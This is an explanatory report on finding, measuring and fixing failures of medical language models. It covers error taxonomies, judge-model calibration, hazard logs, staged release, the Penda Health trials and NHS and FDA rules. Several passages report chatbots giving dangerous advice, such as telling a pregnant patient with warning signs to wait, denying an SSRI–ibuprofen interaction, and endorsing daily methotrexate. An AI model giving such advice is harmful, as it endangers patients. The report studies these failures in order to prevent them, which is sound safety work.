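To measure the error rate in a slice, someone has to decide which messages belong to it. This is slow if there are 12,000 messages. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used software to choose which cases a person should label. The software is trained on a few labelled examples, then selects the cases it classifies with the least confidence. A person labels those, the software is retrained with the new labels, and the process repeats. On several slices, labelling 2% to 10% of the cases was enough to match the accuracy of labelling them all.

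The tests used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, not medical text. Slices with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels to identify. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as comments that made them sad, were harder, and one type of classifier barely improved at identifying them with fewer than 1,000 labels. By analogy, messages from pregnant patients should be fairly easy to find, but messages from patients who play down their symptoms may be harder.

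The best result for one of the harder slices, comments that readers disagreed with, was 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels out of 12,504. Accuracy can mislead here, because if only 15% of cases belong to a slice, software that finds none of them is still 85% accurate. A clinical team should check what share of the cases in the slice the software found. A person also has to recognise the slice first, so the method can find more cases of a known slice but can't identify new slices.

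### Letting a language model write the taxonomy

Slices describe the cases on which a model fails. To describe how it fails, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of human coders to build a taxonomy of errors. Its method, ErrorMap, has two stages.

In the first stage, the model reads one wrong answer together with the question, the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needed, checks the wrong answer against each item, and identifies the first major error. It then writes a short summary and a label, such as "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

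In the second stage, the model receives the labels in batches of up to 500 and proposes no more than 25 categories. It revises them with each new batch, reviews the final list and assigns every error to one category. It can then repeat the process inside each category to create subcategories.

ErrorMap grouped about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, eight of them medical, into 17 categories. The most common was leaving out something the task required (15.6% of failures), followed by misunderstanding the task (11.5%). Factual errors made up 5.7%.

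The ingredient label came from the medical question "what does tasmar contain". GPT-4o named the active ingredient of this Parkinson's drug and explained what it does, but didn't list the inactive ingredients, which include lactose. That omission matters to a patient who must avoid lactose, but another may only want to know the active ingredient. ErrorMap takes the reference answer as given, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

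Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the sorting by showing a second language model each error with its assigned category and one other category picked at random. The second model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is an easy test, because a wrong label can still fit better than a random one. A more informative test would have two clinicians sort a sample without seeing the labels, then calculate kappa between their labels and the first model's.

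A clinical team should also change ErrorMap's prompt, which specifies labels based on general skills rather than subject matter, so "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" becomes "Factual Error". General labels help when comparing models across mathematics, coding and medicine, but in a patient-facing product they would put a wrong dose in the same category as wrong clinic hours.

### Searching for new failures around known ones

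No taxonomy can include failures that the test cases never provoked. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with known failures and uses a language model to write new questions in two ways. *Micro* moves stay close to a known failure. If a model gave bad advice about a severe headache at 35 weeks of pregnancy, a micro move might change the week or add swollen hands. *Macro* moves switch to a subject the search hasn't covered, such as children's doses.

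The search has a limited budget, so it has to choose between questions that have already led to many failures and questions it has barely explored. Each existing question $v$, which the search wrote from an earlier question $u$, gets the score

$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of attempts starting from $v$ that made the model fail, $N(v)$ is the number of those attempts, and $N(u)$ is the number of attempts starting from $u$ or its descendants. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and there have been 12 attempts in all. One question led to six failures in ten attempts and scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10. Another led to one failure in two attempts and scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search tries it next, although its failure rate is lower.

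ProbeLLM then clusters the failures using an embedding of the question and a description of what went wrong, because the question alone would mostly group them by topic. To name a cluster, a language model reads the most typical failures and some at the edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs help it avoid an overly broad description.

Huang and colleagues started from five general, non-clinical benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their search found 11 clusters of failures, compared with two from the benchmarks' own questions. But for the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of failures fitted no cluster, so a team that read only the cluster descriptions would miss those failures.

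Human reviewers judged that 93.6% of the reference answers were correct. The remaining 6.4% matter because a good model can be marked wrong on them. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions in one set of tests. If 6.4% of those questions had incorrect reference answers and GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on all of them, more than a fifth of its failures would be false.

The method also requires questions whose answers software can verify, such as questions about maximum doses or known drug interactions. Clinicians would have to supply the answers to questions like "Should I go to hospital tonight?"

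### The worst answers in LiveMedBench

The cases in *LiveMedBench* come from online forums where verified doctors answer questions, and the collection had reached 2,756 cases by early 2026. Software turns each doctor's reply into a list of criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones a model's answer meets. GPT-4.1 also sorted the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of several leading models, including GPT-5.2, by cause:

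| Presumed cause | Share of each model's 100 worst cases |
|---|---|
| Neglecting the patient's context or failing to use it | 35% to 48% |
| Applying a guideline too generally | 22% to 32% |
| Gaps in knowledge | About 0% to 8% |
| Hallucination | About 0% to 8% |

Normand and colleagues found a similar pattern by hand in the NHS medication reviews, where few failures were factual and many came from applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient. The agreement between such different methods strengthens the evidence that leading models now fail more often at applying medical knowledge than at recalling it.

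In another experiment in the same paper, models could look up medical sources. This raised GPT-5.2's score on new cases only from 36.8% to 37.2%, but it raised the much smaller Qwen3-14B's score from 8.7% to 15.5%. The paper concludes that failures stem from knowledge gaps, which contradicts its own audit. The audit seems right about GPT-5.2, but missing knowledge probably matters more for small models than the audit suggests.

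The 100 lowest-scoring cases are not a fair sample of all failures. An answer can lose points for dangerous statements, but its score can't fall below zero, so a useless answer and a dangerous one can get the same score.

Some of the worst cases may reflect faulty criteria. The average overlap between two models' lists of worst cases was 0.24 (the number of shared cases divided by the number on either list). This means that two lists of 100 shared about 39 cases, whereas chance would produce about four. *LiveMedBench* treats the overlap as low and as evidence that the failures come from the models and not the data, but the shared cases could be hard or could have criteria that no good answer would meet. A clinician should read them before anyone attributes the failures to the models.

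### Turning a mistake in conversation into a test question

Rerunning long conversations with every new model is slow, and a different model may steer the conversation away from the point where the first one failed. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, therefore turned each mistake into a single question. Their pipeline, MedMistake, works as follows:

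1. One language model plays a patient and another plays the doctor.
2. Two judge models score the conversation and note specific mistakes.
3. A language model writes a short message from the patient that contains the facts needed to provoke the same mistake.
4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer it. The question stays in the set if either of them repeats the mistake. If neither does, a language model can write a harder version.
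5. Medical experts check a sample of the mistakes and questions.

In one conversation, a patient with anxiety mentioned taking ibuprofen. The model playing the doctor suggested sertraline or escitalopram and told the patient there were no major interactions, although combining either drug with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in the gut. In the resulting question, the patient describes the anxiety and lists the same medicines.

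GPT-5 or Gemini repeated 3,390 of the 7,010 mistakes (48%). The share was 74% for patient safety and triage but 3% for lifestyle advice. Perhaps most of the lifestyle mistakes were failures to bring up a subject during a long conversation, which a single question can't reproduce.

Experts reviewed 299 of the mistakes and confirmed 211. If the other questions are of similar quality, about 1,000 of the 3,390 are faulty. This is unsurprising because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the judging, extracted the mistakes and wrote the questions. Nothing in the pipeline would catch an error it makes consistently.

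On the confirmed questions, GPT-5.2 scored 53%, the highest of 12 models, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28% and Mistral Large 13%. These scores don't estimate how often the models give bad advice, because the set contains only questions that at least one strong model had already failed. The comparison is also unfair to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the questions were selected based on their failures. Proniakin and colleagues are inconsistent about whether both models had to fail or only one. GPT-5 later answered 44% of the questions correctly, which is consistent with only one having to fail.

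A developer can use this method to build a regression test, a set of past failures to rerun after every update. The developer should also keep the original conversations, because a model can answer a single question correctly but fail to ask what medicines the patient takes during a conversation.

### Judge models and how to check them

All of these results depend on identifying the wrong answers, usually with a judge model. The model takes the question and the answer, often with an answer key or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Two judge models can disagree badly about the same answers, as they did in the triage replication.

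Specific criteria seem to help models grade answers more as physicians do. In *LiveMedBench*, GPT-4.1's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54 when it checked answers against a list of criteria, compared with 0.26 for a judge that gave one overall score. The comparison covered only 50 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

HealthBench, which *LiveMedBench* imitates, also uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each physician-written criterion. When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, it reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.71, about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Matching physicians' agreement is a modest standard, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians often disagreed about HealthBench answers. On *LiveMedBench*, the same judge reached 0.76, but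 two physicians reached 0.89 with each other, so the judge was clearly less reliable than a second physician.

Before relying on a judge, a team should have clinicians mark a sample of its own model's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two figures that matter are *sensitivity*, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and *specificity*, the share of acceptable answers that it does not flag.

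In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in four models' reasoning about hospital records. A clinical expert reviewed 200 cases and confirmed 97% of o3's hallucination flags, 98% of its omission flags and all of its flags for incomplete reasoning. These percentages measure how often o3's flags were correct, but not how many errors it missed.

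They also depend on how common the errors were. The judge flagged omissions in 88% of the answers from one of the four models, Me-LLaMA-70B, and in 3% or fewer from each of the others. If the expert's sample covered the models equally, more than nine in ten of the omission flags were on Me-LLaMA's answers. A judge that flags nearly every answer from such a model will nearly always be right, so the result is weak evidence of the judge's reliability on a good model.

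### Correcting the error rate

A team that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the error rate. If $p$ is the true rate, the judge flags a share $\text{Se}$ (the sensitivity) of the wrong answers, and by mistake a share $1 - \text{Sp}$ of the right ones, where $\text{Sp}$ is the specificity. The flagged rate $f$ is therefore

$$f = p\,\text{Se} + (1-p)(1-\text{Sp})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

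$$p = \frac{f + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of a model's answers. The true rate is

$$p = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.75} = 0.04$$

or 4%, half of what the judge reported. For 1,000 answers, the full picture is:

| | Really wrong | Really acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 32 | 48 |
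| **Judge passes it** | 8 | 912 |

Of the 80 flags, 48 (60%) are false. If the team built a taxonomy from the flagged answers, most of those answers would have nothing wrong with them, and a language model asked to explain each "error" would probably invent an explanation. The correction fixes the rate but can't identify which flags are false, so clinicians should check the flags before anyone sorts them.

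The corrected rate is also very sensitive to the specificity. If clinicians had measured the 95% on 200 acceptable answers, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. The corrected error rate would be 6.5% at a specificity of 97% and zero at 92%. Below 92%, the formula gives a negative number, so the assumed specificity can't be right. A team needs to check far more than 200 acceptable answers when the model makes few errors.

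Sensitivity is harder to measure because the errors the judge missed are hidden among the answers it passed. In this example, the judge passed 920 answers, and eight of them were wrong. A clinician who read a random 200 of them would expect to find fewer than two errors. The team can instead plant known errors in good answers and count how many the judge catches, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

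### The same verdict on right and wrong versions

Planted errors can also show whether a judge is responding to the error at all. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese that differed by one sentence. For example, one note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection and the other the right one. The models read each note separately and had to quote their evidence before deciding whether the note contained an error.

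A model passes a pair only if it flags the wrong version and clears the right one. Thirteen of the 15 models managed this in less than 25% of pairs, the rate that coin flips would achieve. The table shows the two that did better, a medical model and the model with the worst result:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
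| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

The models often found the right place in the text. In one of the English sets, when a model flagged both the correct and the erroneous version of a note, it quoted the erroneous sentence 69% of the time on average. In 38% of these pairs, it quoted the relevant sentence from both versions. These quotations may not show that the model understood the error, because the sentence that names the diagnosis is an obvious one to quote.

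The comparison with coin flips makes the models look worse than they are. Two coin flips often differ, while a model that reads two nearly identical notes tends to give the same verdict on both. MedGemma fell below 25%, yet the average of its sensitivity and specificity is 59%, compared with 50% for a coin. Qwen 3-32B's main problem was that it usually gave both versions the same verdict. When its verdicts differed, its figures imply that it was right roughly four times out of five.

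Standard scores can hide this failure. On the same English set, the three models with the highest F1 scores were the three least likely to get both versions right. If half of the notes contain an error, a judge that flags every note has an F1 of 0.67, even though it can't tell which notes are wrong. Telling the models to prefer "no error" when in doubt didn't solve the problem, and seven of the 15 switched from flagging too much to flagging too little on at least one set.

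The correction formula can't compensate for such a judge's errors. Its denominator is 0.75 in the worked example but only 0.014 for Gemma 3-4B, where an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would change the corrected rate by about 70 points.

Stronger models do better. The August 2025 release of GPT-5 mini got both versions right in 42.3% of pairs on the one set it was tested on, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Judging by its scores, it still gave the same verdict on both versions about half the time. Zhang and Beheshti didn't test the largest commercial models, and today's best ones may do considerably better.

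These models also had no answer key, which makes the task much harder than most marking. When people checked the verdicts of ProbeLLM's judge, which had a reference answer, they agreed with it in every case they reviewed. So a judge may be reliable when it has a clear answer key but unreliable when it has to decide by itself whether advice is sound. A team can test its judge by having a clinician correct only the faulty part of 50 of its model's wrong answers, then checking whether the judge can tell the original answers from the corrected ones.

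A judge's errors can also create false slices. Suppose a model gets 4% of answers wrong in every patient group, but the judge's specificity is 95% for most messages and 90% for messages from patients on many medicines, perhaps because it mistakes unusual but deliberate combinations for errors. It will flag 8.0% of answers to most messages and 12.8% of answers to patients on many medicines. Fresh cases won't expose the mistake if the same judge marks them, because it will have the same bias. Clinicians therefore need to mark the fresh cases themselves, including some from outside the slice for comparison.

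## From a list of failures to a decision on release

By this stage a team has a list of failures, an error rate for each and some guesses about the causes. It still has to decide what to do about each failure, and whether the remaining risk is low enough to let patients use the product.

### The hazard log

Safety engineers record these decisions in a hazard log, a table with a row for each way a product could harm someone. The log in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* also lists the measures against each hazard and a score for the remaining risk.

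Suppose a chatbot's developers write 60 urgent messages from pregnant patients, and the chatbot advises nine of those patients to wait. Turned on its side, the row might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Tells a pregnant patient with warning signs to rest or wait |
| Presumed cause | Doesn't connect the symptom with the pregnancy unless the patient does |
| Severity | Death (the worst realistic outcome, from untreated pre-eclampsia) |
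| Likelihood before the control | 9 of 60 urgent test messages (15%) |
| Control | Software checks each message for pregnancy and a warning sign, and replaces the model's answer with an instruction to call the maternity unit now |
| Owner | A named doctor for the list of warning signs, a named engineer for the software |
| Remaining risk | Still death, but no failures in 300 fresh urgent messages, so a rate of at most about 1%. No protection for patients who don't mention the pregnancy |

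The control makes the failure rarer but no less severe. If the chatbot receives a million messages a week, and 2,000 of them are urgent ones from pregnant patients, a 1% failure rate could still mean up to 20 dangerous answers a week. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should see that number as well as the percentage.

A second cause may need its own row in the log. For example, a patient might mention in her first message that she is 35 weeks pregnant and in her fourth that she is seeing spots. Software that reads one message at a time would miss the combination, so the log needs a separate row for conversations, with its own control and test.

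### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause:

| Response | Causes it can address | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The model has the knowledge but applies it badly, for example by setting the threshold for urgent care too high | Can produce the opposite error |
| Change the model | Weak reasoning or gaps in knowledge | Brings new failures |
| Add retrieval, so that the model looks up trusted sources first | Missing or outdated facts | Doesn't make the model ask about the patient |
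| Route the case to a clinician | Decisions that need an examination, a full record or judgement | Works only if the system recognises the case and the clinician catches the error |
| Narrow the permitted use | Failures confined to a group or topic that software can recognise | Patients may not mention that they belong to the group |
| Do not release | Severe failures with no working control | Patients lose whatever the product did well |

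Retrieval, a popular fix, would have done little for most of the failures in the NHS medication reviews, because few of them were factual errors. Changing the prompt takes little effort and sometimes works well, though the CREOLA team found that one redesign of its note-writing process increased every kind of error. In the Kenyan chatbot, the software closed the session on a new mother with worrying blood pressure, which no change to the prompt could have fixed.

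Sending risky cases to a clinician sounds like the safest option short of not releasing. Suppose a filter passes 90% of the chatbot's dangerous answers to a nurse, who corrects 60% of them. Then

$$0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.54$$

so 46% of the dangerous answers still reach patients. The result may be worse if the filter is itself a language model, because it may overlook the same emergencies as the chatbot.

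Narrowing the use can also cause harm. A chatbot that refuses all questions about pregnancy gives no bad advice about pre-eclampsia, but a pregnant woman who asks about her headache still needs to know where to get care. The refusal has to include this information, and the team has to test it like any other answer.

If no control works for a severe failure, the team shouldn't release the product for the use in which that failure occurs. Before testing, the team should write down which results would stop the release, since people can usually find a reason to accept a bad result once they have announced a launch date.

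### Retesting after a fix

The team should turn every failure it finds into a permanent test and rerun that test after each change. Each test needs several runs, because a model that still gives the dangerous answer one time in five will pass a single run 80% of the time but will pass ten in a row only about 11% of the time.

The permanent tests also need counterparts that call for the opposite answer, such as a pregnant woman who asks about a stuffy nose. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the model tell everyone to go to hospital would pass.

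Passing the old tests is weak evidence that a fix works in general, because the team designed the fix around them. The team also needs to test the fix on cases that nobody used while making the changes. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each on a different set of 25 messages, and all ten have a true failure rate of 20%. There is a 64% chance that at least one prompt fails on two messages or fewer. The team would pick that prompt and report a failure rate of 8% or lower without having improved anything. A final test on messages that weren't used to choose the prompt would tend to give a failure rate of about 20%.

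Held-back cases no longer provide an independent test once the team reads the failures and changes the prompt again. A team that expects several rounds of fixes should therefore prepare several batches of these cases and open one at a time.

A new model version needs a new error analysis as well as a rerun of the permanent tests, because it may pass every old test and still fail in ways nobody has seen. The four chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested, for instance, mostly failed on different questions. The team also needs to do both, on a smaller scale, when it changes the prompt, the sources the model searches or the software around it.

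### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. A nurse might answer patients' messages as usual while the model writes replies that nobody sends, and clinicians later compare the two sets of replies. This tests the model on messages that no one selected or tidied up, at the volume it will have to handle, without exposing patients to its mistakes.

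A silent trial is less informative for a chatbot than for software that flags errors in a record. The patient answers the nurse's questions, not the model's, so the model's conversation with the patient never happens. The trial also can't show what a patient would have done after reading the model's reply. It may also include few emergencies. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, 10,000 messages will contain about ten.

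The team should also decide in advance what to do if the silent model flags an emergency that the nurse missed. Someone could read the most serious flags each day and contact the patients, although the trial would then no longer be entirely silent.

In a staged release, the product first goes to a small group under close supervision, then to larger groups if the results meet a limit that the team set beforehand. The size of each stage determines how rare a failure it is likely to reveal. A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100. If the first stage shows no failures, that is a reason to go on to the second with clinicians still reading the answers.

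### The Penda Health study

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used both methods. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and flag possible errors. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks optional reading, and a red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but does not have to follow.

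The first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when clinicians requested it. Penda reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in 99; the other had too little documentation to judge. The rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as 3%, and the review covered a version that Penda then replaced with one that ran automatically. After more testing by its own staff, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other half, the tool ran silently.

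The paper's summary gives the number of visits as 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without). A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. From March onwards, after a month of getting used to the tool, the group with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
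|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

Errors were common in both groups. The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

The live release also exposed problems that testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became so slow that its advice arrived too late, and Penda had to rewrite the code. Some clinicians wrote up their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, roughly the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

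Penda made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and later by 12.7%. The difference between these reductions isn't quite statistically significant either (P ≈ 0.07), but together with the alert figures it suggests that accurate alerts had little effect until clinicians saw them in time and acted on them. An analysis of the model's answers alone would not have shown this.

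The physicians judged only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better records of the same care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). After eight days, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not significant. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

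Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, five of them from the group without the tool. In three of those five, AI Consult had raised hidden red alerts that might have prevented the error if staff had seen them. However, hidden red alerts remained on 40% of visits, so one or two of any five reports would have had them anyway. The content of the alerts is better evidence. In one of the three cases, a young adult with chest pain died, and the alerts had called for closer examination of the patient's heart and lungs. No report described advice that caused harm, but in one case from the group with the tool, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that was unsuitable in early pregnancy.

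A later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, so the tool may have had no effect.

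Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red-alert outputs and judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 (1.1%) in the worst category. A failure that occurs in 1.1% of outputs has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in a review of 99 cases, so Penda's early audit could easily have missed it.

Studies of live use also have limits. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. Both studies also had a clinician between the model and the patient, so neither shows how patients would fare with GPT-4o's advice alone.

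### What regulators require

England has two safety standards for health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as legally required for developers who want the NHS to adopt their technology. They must set up a system for managing clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. For a full assessment, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, they also submit a risk management plan, a hazard log that tracks each update, and a safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough. NHS England issues a Clinical Authority to Release once it has signed off all the evidence.

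A hospital or GP practice then has to check the developer's compliance and assess the risks of using the product in its own setting. NHS England advises against adopting anything that doesn't meet the standards.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, which could extend to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers only when it revises the standards. It also acknowledges that the current versions don't adequately cover AI. Its consultation on the revision closed on September 11, 2026. The standards are for technology that the NHS adopts, so they largely don't cover a general chatbot used at home.

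In the United States, the main question is whether a product legally counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it is for health professionals, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. FDA's final guidance from January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to software for patients or carers if it meets the definition of a device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the guidance doesn't explain how to apply those policies to decision support for patients.

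Some patient-facing products reach the market without FDA review. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added AI-written wellness advice to its glucose sensors in 2024 and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA. Under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, some companies can sell products without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One of them, Limbic, offers therapy by phone with an AI voice.

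The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on August 18, 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would judge risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The paper also discusses testing a product's competence, somewhat as medical schools test trainees. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as proposing to evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the underlying model alone. That rule would be sensible because prompts and surrounding software have caused several of the failures described above.

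None of this is binding, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA has therefore not yet settled what hazard analysis it will expect for generative AI that advises patients, but a product that counts as a device must still meet the ordinary rules for devices.

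### Reviewing failures after release

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review a death or complication to learn from it without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposed that health organisations do the same for errors and near misses that involve AI.

A clinician who notices a problem records the patient's situation, the prompt, the output, what a safe output would have been and what harm could have followed. Investigators add the model version and the software logs if they can get them. A panel then classifies the case in four steps and assigns the corrective action an owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan.

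One of the five worked cases concerns a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who asks a new doctor for more methotrexate. Patients with arthritis take this drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill. Her old records gave no schedule, but the label on her bottle read "daily", and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended a refill at that dose. In shortened form, the classification is:

| Step | Methotrexate case |
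|---|---|
| Trigger (what exposed the weakness) | Incomplete records and a wrong label |
| Mechanism (how the risk arose) | The model trusted the label and overlooked a known danger |
| Clinical pathway (the effect on care) | A recommendation that could cause severe poisoning |
| Corrective action | A fixed software check on how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills |

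Two reviewers agreed on all four steps in all five cases. That is weak evidence that others would agree, because both reviewers helped write the proposal and they labelled each case with its own description instead of choosing from a fixed list. The five cases are also illustrations and include no owners or deadlines. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method prospectively.

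A case like this can supply several new tests. The original prompt becomes a permanent test, and the team can create others by varying the trigger. They can change the label to "weekly", remove it, or have the patient insist that her last doctor told her to take the drug every day. The weekly version also tests whether the new software check lets a correct prescription through. If the check blocks too many correct prescriptions, clinicians will learn to click past it.

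The team then updates the hazard log, but it can't calculate the likelihood of each failure from reported cases alone. Clinicians report only the errors they notice and connect with the AI, so the count is too low by an unknown amount. The team can use the reports to decide which failures to look for, but it has to check a new sample of cases to estimate how common they are.

The proposal excludes patients' own use of consumer chatbots, where no clinician is present to notice the error. Developers of these products need another way to learn about failures, such as a button that lets patients send in the conversation, or a contact for doctors whose patients followed bad advice. They also have to record the model version and the exact messages. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody could turn it into a test.
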